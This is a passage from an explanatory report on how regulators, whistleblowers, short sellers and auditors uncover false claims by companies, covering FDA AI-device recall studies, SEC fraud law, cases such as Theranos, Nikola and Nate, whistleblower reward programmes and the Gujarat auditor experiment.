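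These figures are several years old, and some of the mismatches they count may be innocent. A public summary is far shorter than the full file, so FDA reviewers may have known about AI features it left out. The researchers also counted the word "algorithm" as AI-related language, though it could describe almost any software. They stressed they were not accusing anyone of selling unsafe devices.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj et al., 2025) found that about half of the devices had a reported clinical performance study when the FDA authorized them. For a quarter, the public documents explicitly stated that no such study had been done. Of the reported studies, only 2% were randomized trials.

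Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for stronger evidence in their August 2026 census. Of the 1,357 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025, they could link 34 to a registered trial, and only three of those trials measured an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. They found the trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, so they may have missed trials that weren't linked there. They also caution that a lack of published evidence does not prove poor oversight, because the FDA has information the public cannot see.

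If thin testing lets faulty devices through, devices without clinical validation might be recalled more often. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recall events in total, counting each recall number separately for each device. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these events.

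Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. About 3.4% of all the AI-enabled devices had a recall within that first year.

Lee and colleagues then adjusted for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall compared with devices from other companies. The researchers suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too soon. Another possible reason is that public companies sell many more units, so more users could find a fault. The US health department, which includes the FDA, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

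A newer analysis makes the link between recalls and a lack of clinical testing look weaker. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024, by which time companies had recalled 43. In the raw figures, companies recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study (17 of 218) and 2.6% of those with one (13 of 505). But they also recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with hardware and only 2.1% of those that were software alone, so other differences between devices matter too.

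Once Ren and colleagues took such differences into account, most of the gap disappeared. For a typical imaging device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a clinical study (uncertainty range 1.6% to 16.8%) and 3.7% with one (1.2% to 12.7%). They highlight a higher risk for devices whose public documents did not say whether anyone had done a study, with an estimated recall rate 1.39 times the usual one. The 95% interval for that estimate runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with no difference.

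The two recall studies cover many of the same devices, so they do not independently confirm each other. It seems plausible that clinical testing catches faults that would otherwise lead to a recall, but neither study shows that it does.

Recalls are even weaker evidence about a company's honesty. A recall shows that somebody found a problem that needed correcting, but not what the company knew when it applied. Clearance does not usually require a clinical study, so a company can truthfully tell the FDA that it ran none, and its device may still fail in a hospital whose patients differ from those in the test data.

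A clean recall record is weak evidence that a company told the FDA the truth. A company that looks hard for faults and reports them promptly may have more recalls than one that hides them, as Magellan did for years. Companies can repair software with an update that nobody labels a recall, and Lee and colleagues did not count those updates. Device makers also report injuries late or incompletely. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) describes one count that was missing at least 12,000 adverse events.

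An investigator could still use an early recall as a lead. They would then obtain the company's internal test results and complaint files from before the clearance, and compare them with what the company told the FDA when it signed the truthfulness statement.

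## How do securities regulators catch overstated claims about technology?

Unlike the FDA, which asks a device maker for test results before the device goes on sale, the SEC does not ask technology companies for tests. The Securities Act of 1933 requires "full and fair disclosure", a phrase the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), but it does not require a good product. A start-up whose machine barely works may sell shares as long as it tells investors so, and they decide whether the risk is worth taking. Most enforcement therefore comes after investors have paid.

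Many technology companies raise money privately, from venture capital funds and rich individuals. They usually file no registration statement, so their claims don't get even the limited advance review that the SEC gives a prospectus. The fraud rules still apply to them. Theranos, a blood-testing company, and Nate, a shopping app, both raised money this way.

### What the SEC has to prove

The SEC's main rule against fraud, Rule 10b-5, forbids misstating a material fact, or omitting one if the omission makes the company's other statements misleading. The SEC must show that a statement was false or misleading, material, made with scienter (intent to deceive, or recklessness), and connected to the purchase or sale of securities. Shareholders who sue for damages must also show that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it.

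A lie in a press release can be securities fraud, but the same lie told only to a safety regulator may not be, because nobody traded on it.

If the SEC cannot prove scienter, meaning intent to deceive or recklessness, it can use Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act. That section prohibits obtaining money through false statements when selling securities, and the SEC only has to prove negligence.

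The law is even stricter about registration statements. Under Section 11 of the same act, investors who bought the shares can sue over an untrue or missing material fact without proving intent. They don't even have to prove that they relied on the statement, according to the law firm Hunton's *Omnicare Clarifies Standards for Liability for Statements of Opinion Under Section 11*. They can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company can't use this defence. If the maker of the sepsis monitor printed "98% accurate" in its prospectus because an analyst had copied the wrong column, it would not have committed fraud, but it could still owe its shareholders damages.

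Courts treat claims as immaterial if they are too vague for any reasonable investor to rely on. Lawyers call these claims puffery. "We take safety seriously" is probably puffery, but "Outside experts test every model before we release it" is not, because somebody can check it. The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *Omnicare*, using the example of a chief executive who claims that the company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. That is a "determinate, verifiable statement", and it is false if a competitor released a higher-resolution television a month earlier, even if the chief executive doesn't know about it.

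Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, shareholders generally cannot win damages over a company's forecast if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what might go wrong, or if the shareholders cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. These limits do not apply to forecasts made in an initial public offering or to cases brought by the SEC.

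In August 2026 the SEC took action over forecasts made by GenesisAI, a start-up that planned an online marketplace for AI models. The company had raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 small investors while projecting revenue of up to $250 million by 2024. Some form of the marketplace existed, and in October 2021 the company's crowdfunding page described a test version with 23 models, according to the SEC complaint. But the SEC alleged that the business was never commercially viable, that valuations of more than $200 million were based on the founder's own guesses, and that a supposed waiting list of customers did not exist. The SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) describes the misstatements as negligent because the company and its founder should have known that the projections had no reasonable basis. Without admitting the allegations, the founder agreed to give up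 $50,000 plus interest and pay a $50,000 penalty.

A company can also mislead investors by saying nothing, but the SEC's fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, covers only some omissions. Macquarie Infrastructure owned terminals that stored a heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency capped the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5%, to take effect by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its offering documents. Its shares fell 41% in 2018, when it announced that customers were renting less storage. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that shareholders cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a "pure omission", even if another SEC rule required the company to disclose the fact. They can sue over an omission only if it turns something the company said into a misleading half-truth.

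Suppose a developer runs ten safety tests and its model fails one. Publishing nothing about the tests would be a pure omission, while announcing only the nine passes would probably be a half-truth. The SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules against a company that stays silent, and Section 11 covers required facts omitted from a registration statement. Outside those cases, the ruling gives a cautious company some reason to publish less about its tests.

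### "We believe our system is safe"

Suppose a developer puts this sentence in its prospectus, and a year later the system helps somebody cause serious harm and the share price collapses. *Omnicare* protects sincere opinions that turn out wrong, so the harm alone would not make the sentence untrue.

If a company says it believes its system is safe, shareholders could win a lawsuit by showing that nobody in charge held that belief. A message in which the chief executive told a colleague that the system was not ready would be strong evidence. Shareholders could also win if the statement contained a false fact. For example, "We believe our system is safe because an outside laboratory tested it for six months" includes a factual claim about testing, which shareholders could check by asking for the laboratory's invoices.

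It is harder to decide what "we believe our system is safe" implies about the checks the company has done. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the Court concluded that a similar statement, "We believe our conduct is lawful", could be "misleadingly incomplete" if the company had not consulted a lawyer. By the same logic, the safety statement would probably mislead if no qualified person had tested the system, or if they had tested only an earlier version.

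A safety claim might also mislead if the company's safety team had advised against release. Shareholders need specific facts of this kind, and Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* gives the example of a lawyer's warning that the company's conduct was unlawful. But a company does not have to disclose every doubt. In the Supreme Court's example, it could keep quiet about one junior lawyer who disagreed with six senior colleagues. One engineer's worry would probably not have to be disclosed either.

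Courts also read a claim together with the warnings around it. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, wrote that it believed its contracts were legal, but warned on the same page that the authorities might later interpret the law differently. A developer that followed its safety claim with a frank page on how safety tests can miss dangerous abilities would be difficult to sue.

Justice Antonin Scalia thought the majority went too far. In his view, an opinion does not normally imply any particular level of investigation unless the speaker is an expert, such as a jeweller who estimates a ring's value. A developer that describes its own model might well count as an expert, so the sentence could be risky even under this narrower rule.

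All these arguments depend on documents the company holds. Omnicare's shareholders had some help because the government had already sued the company over alleged kickbacks from drug makers. SCOTUSblog's *An opinion on opinions* traces the settlements to a whistleblower's lawsuit. They came to almost $200 million, without an admission of guilt. The shareholders could also cite a warning from one of Omnicare's lawyers that a contract carried a "heightened risk" under the kickback laws.

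### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and told investors that its small analyser could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. From 2013 the company sold tests to the public in Walgreens pharmacies, mostly in Arizona. It raised more than $700 million. According to *The First Real Test*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the SEC later alleged that the analyser could perform only a limited number of tests and that Theranos ran most samples on modified machines made by other companies.

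Holmes had also told investors that the US military was using the technology in Afghanistan and that Theranos would take in more than $100 million in 2014. The SEC alleged that the military had never deployed it there and that the company's revenue that year was a little over $100,000.

The FDA did not review the analyser before Theranos used it on patients. At the time, the agency did not usually require clearance for tests that a laboratory designed and ran in-house, and Theranos sent its customers' blood to its own laboratories. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a separate federal agency, oversaw laboratory quality but did not decide whether new inventions worked.

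A routine check might have exposed the Theranos analyser. Laboratories must regularly test samples from an outside body without knowing the correct values, and must treat them like patients' samples. Theranos ran these samples on its commercial machines rather than on its own analyser. Tyler Shultz, an employee whose grandfather sat on the company's board, saw that the analyser gave different results. In 2014 he wrote to New York State's health department under a false name, complained to Holmes and resigned.

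Erika Cheung, a former Theranos laboratory worker, wrote to CMS in September 2015, and its inspectors arrived later that month. Former employees had also been talking to John Carreyrou, a reporter at *The Wall Street Journal*, despite threats from the company's lawyers. In October, Carreyrou reported that at the end of 2014 Theranos had been using its own analyser for only 15 of the more than 200 tests it sold.

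FDA inspectors had also visited Theranos by then. That July the agency had cleared a single Theranos test, for a herpes virus, and the company publicised the decision as a sign of its quality. In August and September the inspectors found that the tiny tube Theranos used to collect blood was itself an uncleared medical device, which the company was shipping across state lines. They also criticised how the company handled complaints and its records on whether the tube's design worked.

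CMS found more serious problems. In January 2016 it told Theranos that faults at its California laboratory put patients in "immediate jeopardy". The faults involved a clotting test that doctors use to set blood thinner doses. A wrong result can lead to a stroke or dangerous bleeding. Theranos later voided two years of results from its analyser. In July CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate and barred Holmes from owning or running a laboratory for two years.

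The SEC charged Theranos and Holmes in March 2018, more than two years after Carreyrou's article. Holmes settled without admitting or denying the allegations. She paid $500,000, returned 18.9 million shares, gave up voting control and accepted a ten-year ban from serving as an officer or director of a public company. In January 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients, and the judge later sentenced her to more than eleven years in prison. Another jury convicted the company's former president, Ramesh Balwani, of defrauding both investors and patients.

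The laboratory inspectors could open the quality records and see how often the machines had failed, which investors had not done before they paid. But the inspectors might have come much later without Cheung's letter, and the check with unknown samples had not worked because Theranos chose which machine was tested.

### Nikola and the rolling truck

Nikola, which planned to build electric and hydrogen trucks, published a video of a prototype that seemed to be driving along a road but was actually rolling downhill. Hindenburg Research, a short seller, revealed this in September 2020, three months after Nikola went public. Short sellers bet that a share price will fall, so they have a reason both to look for lies and to exaggerate them. Hindenburg's evidence was easy for others to check, because it had an insider's text messages about towing the truck to the top of a hill and had found the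 road.

Nikola replied that it had never claimed the truck in the video was moving under its own power. The company's founder, Trevor Milton, resigned within two weeks. In 2021 Nikola agreed to pay the SEC $125 million without admitting or denying the findings. A jury convicted Milton of fraud in 2022, and the judge sentenced him to four years in prison, but he stayed free during the appeal. President Trump fully pardoned him in March 2025.

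### Companies that claimed to use AI

In March 2024 the SEC announced settlements with two investment advisers over exaggerated claims about their use of AI, which it called "AI washing". Delphia claimed that its AI used clients' data, such as their spending and social media activity, and could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big", but it had never built an algorithm that used the data this way. Global Predictions advertised itself as the "first regulated AI financial advisor", which the SEC found to be false. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, both without admitting or denying the findings.

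Registered investment advisers must give SEC examiners access to their records, which helped in Delphia's case. The firm told examiners in 2021 that it had not used the data, but it continued to make similar claims in public for some time. Ordinary technology start-ups don't undergo these examinations.

Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice assistant that took drive-through orders. It told investors that the product removed the need for human order-takers. According to the SEC's order of January 2025, another company owned and operated the speech recognition in the first units Presto deployed. When Presto introduced its own version, the vast majority of orders still needed help from a person. Presto's later securities filings disclosed that workers in places such as the Philippines were helping with orders, and Bloomberg reported this in December 2023. The SEC ordered Presto to commit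 no further violations but did not fine it.

Kubient, an advertising-technology company, invented test results. Its product was meant to detect fake views of online advertisements, which cheat the companies paying for the ads. When Kubient first sold shares to the public, its offering documents described a successful trial on hundreds of millions of rows of data, in which the product supposedly prevented about 300% more fraud than its competitors. According to the SEC, Kubient had analysed no actual data. The SEC also accused the former chief executive, Paul Roberts, of lying to the company's auditors. Roberts pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison, as Quinn Emanuel recounts.

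The Nate case may be the first of these AI cases to go to trial. Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, told venture capital firms that its app used AI to complete purchases on any shopping site "without human intervention", apart from a few difficult orders. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, the app automated "effectively zero percent" of orders. Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center allegedly entered the orders by hand. The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) announced a parallel civil case and put the money raised at more than $42 million.

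Investors asked questions before they paid, but Saniger allegedly restricted access to an internal dashboard that showed the automation rate and told staff that the rate was a trade secret. Investors would not have learned much by trying the app either. After a storm disrupted the Philippine call center in October 2021, the company opened another in Romania and handled investors' orders first so that they would not notice the delay, according to the indictment as reported by CBS News.

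People inside the company had access to the data. In June 2022, Malique Morris reported in The Information's *'AI' Shopping Startup Exaggerated Tech Capabilities to Potential Investors* that workers in the Philippines had entered a significant portion of Nate's 2021 orders by hand, sometimes hours after the customer clicked. Two people with direct knowledge of the company's practices had told the publication this. Saniger allegedly kept telling investors that people handled only limited tasks. Nate collapsed in 2023, and prosecutors brought charges in April 2025, almost three years after the article.

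The allegations against Saniger remain unproved. He pleaded not guilty in December 2025. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that the terms of his $250,000 bond allow him to live in Spain. In June 2026, Quinn Emanuel reported that pretrial motions were due in September and that the court had scheduled a status conference for November 5.

Investigators didn't have to work out how accurate an AI system was in any of these cases. The FTC's case against Workado did depend on accuracy. Workado claimed its detector was "98% accurate", but the model behind it caught only about 53% of AI-written everyday prose. Anyone with the model and a set of texts of known origin could repeat the measurement without internal emails or a whistleblower.

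The FTC also had less to prove than the SEC does under Rule 10b-5. It can act against deceptive advertising without showing that the company meant to deceive, and it expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them.

### Enforcement in 2026

The SEC's new cases in 2026 were mostly small. In February it sued C-Hear, a Texas start-up that had raised more than $4.2 million. In *C-Hear, Inc.; Adena Harmon* (2026), the SEC accuses the company of falsely claiming that outside parties were running trials of its main software and that the federal government had tried and failed to hack one of its products. Both claims relied on the credibility of outsiders, but an investor could have checked them by asking for a contact at the testers or in the government and calling.

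In May the SEC accused a Texas man of running a $12 million Ponzi scheme in which he promised to trade cryptocurrency with an AI bot, according to Corso (2026), in *SEC Says AI Crypto Trading Bot Was $12M Ponzi Scheme*. Prosecutors won a related case that August, when a California jury convicted the founder of Block Bits, a cryptocurrency start-up, of deceiving investors by claiming that its automatic trading platform was operating. The co-founder testified for the prosecution under a plea agreement, according to Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud*.

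The SEC has also looked at larger AI companies. Its enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures to make sure investors "know what they're getting into" (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). The concern at the time was mainly financial, after a fall in technology shares and worries about companies that invest in their own customers.

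The SEC has lost hundreds of enforcement employees in two years, according to Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division*. It filed 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 (SEC, 2026), 40% fewer than the 583 it filed two years earlier. The agency's leaders reply that the number of cases is a poor measure of success, which is fair, since one large fraud can do more damage than fifty late filings. They also hope to use AI to find suspicious disclosures sooner. In its review of the year, *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects a new analytics office to help the SEC spot anomalies earlier and send companies more targeted requests for documents.

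Private lawsuits challenge some of the claims that regulators do not pursue. Shareholders filed 16 class actions over AI-related claims in 2025, up from seven in 2023, according to Cornerstone Research figures that Quinn Emanuel cites. But shareholders' lawyers usually cannot demand internal documents until a case survives a motion to dismiss, so these suits tend to follow a news report or a fall in the share price.

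### Proving that a technology does not work

Most of the companies in these cases claimed to have technology that did not exist or did not work. The analyser could not run the tests, the truck could not drive, and people were doing the AI's job. Such claims are fairly easy to disprove once an investigator has access to the company. If Nate's AI had really handled 95% of orders, the chance that people had handled all ten orders in a random sample from the company's logs would be about one in ten trillion.

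Claims that a system is safe are often claims about small risks, which are hard to check with only a few observations. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a serious accident at 1 in 1,000 per year, but the true chance is 1 in 50. Although the developer has understated the risk twentyfold, there is about a 90% chance that five years will pass without an accident. An accident in that time is about 19 times as likely under the true risk as under the claimed one, so it would be good evidence that the estimate was too low, but it would not show that the developer knew this.

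To prove deception, an investigator would do better to look for the developer's own risk estimates. If its safety staff had put the risk at 1 in 50 in an internal memo, but the developer had put it at 1 in 1,000 in the prospectus, a court could compare the two documents without deciding how dangerous the system was.

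## Which ways of checking companies' claims have worked?

An internal memo can expose a false safety claim only if someone who has read it speaks up or an outsider gets hold of it. In the cases so far, employees, customers, doctors, reporters and one short seller exposed most of the false claims. But those are famous cases, and finding out who usually catches fraud requires a much larger set.

### Who finds corporate fraud

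Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. They kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets and dropped, among others, suits that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. This left 216 alleged frauds, including those at Enron and WorldCom. For each one, they searched about 800 news articles to find the person or organization that first brought it to light. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower.

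In 152 of the cases, someone other than the company's board or management exposed the fraud. Employees exposed 17% of these, short sellers 14.5% and financial analysts about 14%. The media and industry regulators each exposed 13%, outside auditors 10.5%, the SEC 7% and shareholders' lawyers 3%.

These percentages are shares of the frauds that were exposed, so they don't measure how good each group is at finding fraud. A large company may have tens of thousands of employees, and most of them never see anything wrong. The figure for employees is probably too low, since a reporter who broke a story may have had a secret tip from an employee.

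Still, the pattern makes sense. Employees come across evidence at work, and an industry regulator can demand records for one purpose and find a different kind of fraud. Short sellers have to search public documents, but they make money if they are right. Dyck and colleagues estimate that a potential detector was 23 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud if there was money in doing so, and 15 points less likely without direct access to inside information. Access seemed to matter less in the biggest cases. When they weighted frauds by the size of the fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24%, presumably because a big scandal is worth more of a reporter's time.

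### How much fraud nobody finds

A list of detected frauds leaves out the ones that nobody caught. To estimate how many there were, researchers needed a group of companies that had suddenly come under much closer scrutiny.

Enron's collapse in late 2001 destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which also audited about a fifth of large US public companies. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to fear that these companies were hiding fraud too. Reporters and short sellers also examined the companies more closely. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, treated the episode as a natural experiment. They counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, when no company could have known that the extra scrutiny was coming.

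Suppose that Andersen had 1,000 clients, that other auditors also had 1,000, and that 100 companies in each group were committing fraud. The extra scrutiny exposes all 100 frauds among Andersen's former clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposes 33 in the other group. Nobody can see the 67 that remain hidden. But anyone can count the exposed frauds in each group and divide 33 by 100, which gives the ordinary chance of detection:

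chance of detection = rate of exposed fraud among other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud among former Andersen clients

The real data gave a best estimate of 33% for the detection rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. The estimate depends on what counts as fraud, and was 29% for securities frauds that auditors helped to expose and 52% for cases in which the SEC had issued an accounting enforcement release. The researchers used the detection rate to work back from the known cases to the total, and estimated that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year (interval 7% to 14%).

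The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000, before Andersen's collapse, and found no sign that its clients were worse. The groups did differ in other ways, such as Andersen having more utilities and fewer banks as clients. If Andersen's clients did cheat more, the method would overstate how much fraud stays hidden.

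The estimate also assumes that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud, which is unlikely. If it exposed only 80 of the 100 frauds in the example, the estimated detection rate would be 33 out of 80, or 41%, instead of the true 33%. Enron also made people suspicious of other companies, which pushes the estimate up too. The researchers therefore regard one-third as an upper limit on the share of frauds that come to light.

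These frauds are all alleged, because the companies settled before any court decided whether anyone intended to deceive. The figures also concern large companies' statements to investors more than twenty years ago, so the share of false safety claims that regulators miss could be quite different.

### Paying insiders to come forward

If employees often know about wrongdoing and money makes people more likely to report it, governments can try paying them. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the SEC to reward people whose information leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in penalties. The reward is 10% to 30% of what the SEC collects and comes from a fund of money collected from earlier offenders. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), whistleblowers must bring original information and come forward before investigators ask. The agency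 can reduce rewards for people who waited too long to report, which it did eight times that year, and for people who took part in the wrongdoing or profited from it. One whistleblower who had saved the staff a great deal of work received nothing because the SEC had not collected any money by the time of the final order.

The total value of SEC whistleblower awards varies a lot from year to year. The SEC awarded $600 million in fiscal 2023 and $255 million in 2024, according to Whistleblower Network News, but only about $60 million in 2025. Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026) reports that the total rose to more than $158 million in fiscal 2026, across 65 awards. One large case can make up much of a year's total. In 2024 two people shared about $98 million, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024).

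The False Claims Act is much older and works through the courts. It penalises companies that knowingly make false claims for government money, for example by billing Medicare for treatment that patients did not need. A private person with evidence can sue on the government's behalf (a *qui tam* suit), and the government then decides whether to take over the case. The company can owe three times the government's losses plus penalties, and the whistleblower typically receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

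The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reported a record year. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 suits, and whistleblower suits from that year and earlier accounted for more than $5.3 billion of the total. Health care cases made up over $5.7 billion. Not all of the money has been collected, because the total includes a $1.6 billion judgment that was on appeal against Janssen, a drug maker owned by Johnson & Johnson, as the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes.

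Defendants are also asking courts to abolish these suits, arguing that the Constitution does not let a private person use the government's power to enforce the law. A federal judge in Florida agreed in one case, but the appeals court reversed that decision in September 2026, ruling on only one of the three constitutional arguments. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) notes that three Supreme Court justices have shown interest in the question.

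Both programmes work better against some lies than others. The SEC pays for information about securities violations, so an engineer who knows only that the company lied to a safety regulator may not qualify for a payment. The False Claims Act applies to false claims for public money. It covers many medical products because Medicare buys them, but lying to the FDA about a product does not automatically make the claims for payment sent to Medicare false. In *D'Agostino v. ev3* (2016), a former salesman accused a device maker of misleading the FDA to win approval for Onyx, a liquid that doctors inject to block malformed blood vessels in the brain. The federal appeals court in Boston rejected the suit, partly because the FDA had heard the accusations and left the approval in place.

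#### Do rewards reduce fraud?

There is fairly good evidence that rewards encourage whistleblowers to come forward. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim rewards under the False Claims Act, employees exposed 41% of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, compared with 14% in all other industries. Health care companies differ from others in many respects, but the gap remained after adjustment for industry characteristics. The successful *qui tam* whistleblowers in the sample collected an average of $46.7 million each.

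It is harder to show that whistleblower rewards make companies cheat less. In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies newly exposed to the threat of whistleblowers by the SEC's rewards with companies that already faced a similar threat under state law. Several states had false-claims laws that could reach a company if the state's pension fund owned its shares. Berger and Lee found that the likelihood of accounting fraud fell by roughly 12% to 22% at the newly exposed companies, relative to the others.

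That effect is moderate and believable. But nobody assigned companies to the two groups at random, and Berger and Lee, like everyone else in this field, had to rely on imperfect signs of fraud.

*Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) used Medicare's payment records to estimate how much whistleblower cases saved. After cases that produced about $1.9 billion in settlements, Medicare's spending on the treatments in question fell well below the level Leder-Luis would otherwise have expected. He estimated that this saved about $18.9 billion over five years. He studied some of the larger cases, so the average suit probably saves much less.

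#### Weak tips and retaliation

Critics worry that rewards attract cranks and fortune hunters. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people who had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Staff still have to separate the useful tips from the rest.

The SEC pays nothing for bad tips, however, and it can permanently bar people who keep filing frivolous claims for awards, as it did to five people in 2025. In an early version of their whistleblower paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) found that rewards for exposing fraud against the government improved detection without increasing frivolous suits. The two prolific tipsters are a nuisance, but the SEC could probably filter out their tips, so they don't seem to be a good argument against the programme.

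Companies also complain that rewards encourage employees to go straight to the government rather than give managers a chance to fix the problem. To address this, the SEC can give larger awards to people who used the company's own reporting system.

Retaliation is the more serious problem. Of the employees whom Dyck and colleagues could name, 82% alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Many said they would not blow the whistle again. In 45% of the cases the employee stayed anonymous, as the seven employees at Endovascular did when they wrote to the FDA.

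Laws against retaliation may not help much by themselves. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave whistleblowers at public companies new protections. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that these made employees more willing to come forward, though they had only a few years of data. Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation is also narrow. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that it covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee who first warns the boss, as most would, has to rely on other laws.

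A large reward can make up for a whistleblower's lost career, and the SEC accepts anonymous tips through a lawyer. Neither helps much when the information concerns a real danger but doesn't involve securities fraud or government money. In that case, whistleblowers may have only a legal right to report, which is roughly the position of staff at AI developers in California.

### Inspectors whom the company pays

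Governments often leave checking to private firms that the inspected company chooses and pays. For example, device makers hired the laboratories that copied test results. In Europe, private certifiers also decide whether riskier medical devices can be sold.

The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, on the understanding that PIP used a medical-grade silicone gel. But PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel it made from industrial silicone.

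TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that his staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors did not test the implants or check the purchasing records. A German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. That seems likely, since PIP could not have filled thousands of implants with the approved gel without buying it.

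Surgeons noticed that PIP implants were rupturing unusually often. In March 2010 inspectors from the French medicines agency went to the factory and found the industrial silicone. By then, about 300,000 women worldwide had received the implants. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

The certifier had not clearly broken the rules. In the German patient's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that certifiers had to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records only if they had evidence that something might be wrong. An inspector who looks only at what the company provides is unlikely to find such evidence.

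In September 2013 the European Commission recommended that certifiers visit medical device makers without warning at least once every three years. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which took full effect in 2021, made surprise visits compulsory but required them only once every five years, in addition to regular announced visits. During a surprise visit, certifiers must also test a sample of the products. Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers.

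A surprise visit would probably have caught PIP, because its staff needed time to hide the gel. Surprise visits give less protection against a company like Magellan, which could leave the records of a fault in its files whether or not it knew inspectors were coming. Announced visits can also catch cheating, as the FDA's visit to the Huatongwei laboratory did.

### The Gujarat experiment

PIP is only one case, so it can't show how much the certifier's fee contributed to the failure. The best evidence on that question comes from a randomized experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013.

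Many factories in Gujarat must have a yearly environmental audit by a private firm, which measures their pollution and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports too many violations may not get next year's contract.

The experiment covered 473 plants in two heavily polluted industrial regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for a new system, and the rest continued to hire auditors as before, according to the evaluation organization 3ie. The new system changed four things:

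- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool. The fee was high enough to pay for proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency went back to a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits were the back-checks.
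- In the second year, auditors received a bonus for accurate reports.

The researchers also needed to know how honest auditors were under the old system, so they sent the agency to plants in both groups. A single mismatch between an auditor's reading and the agency's would prove little, because a factory's smoke varies from day to day. But honest auditors' readings would be too high about as often as too low.

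In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that under the old system, auditors' reports clustered just below the legal limit, while true emissions were usually higher. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust that damages lungs, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

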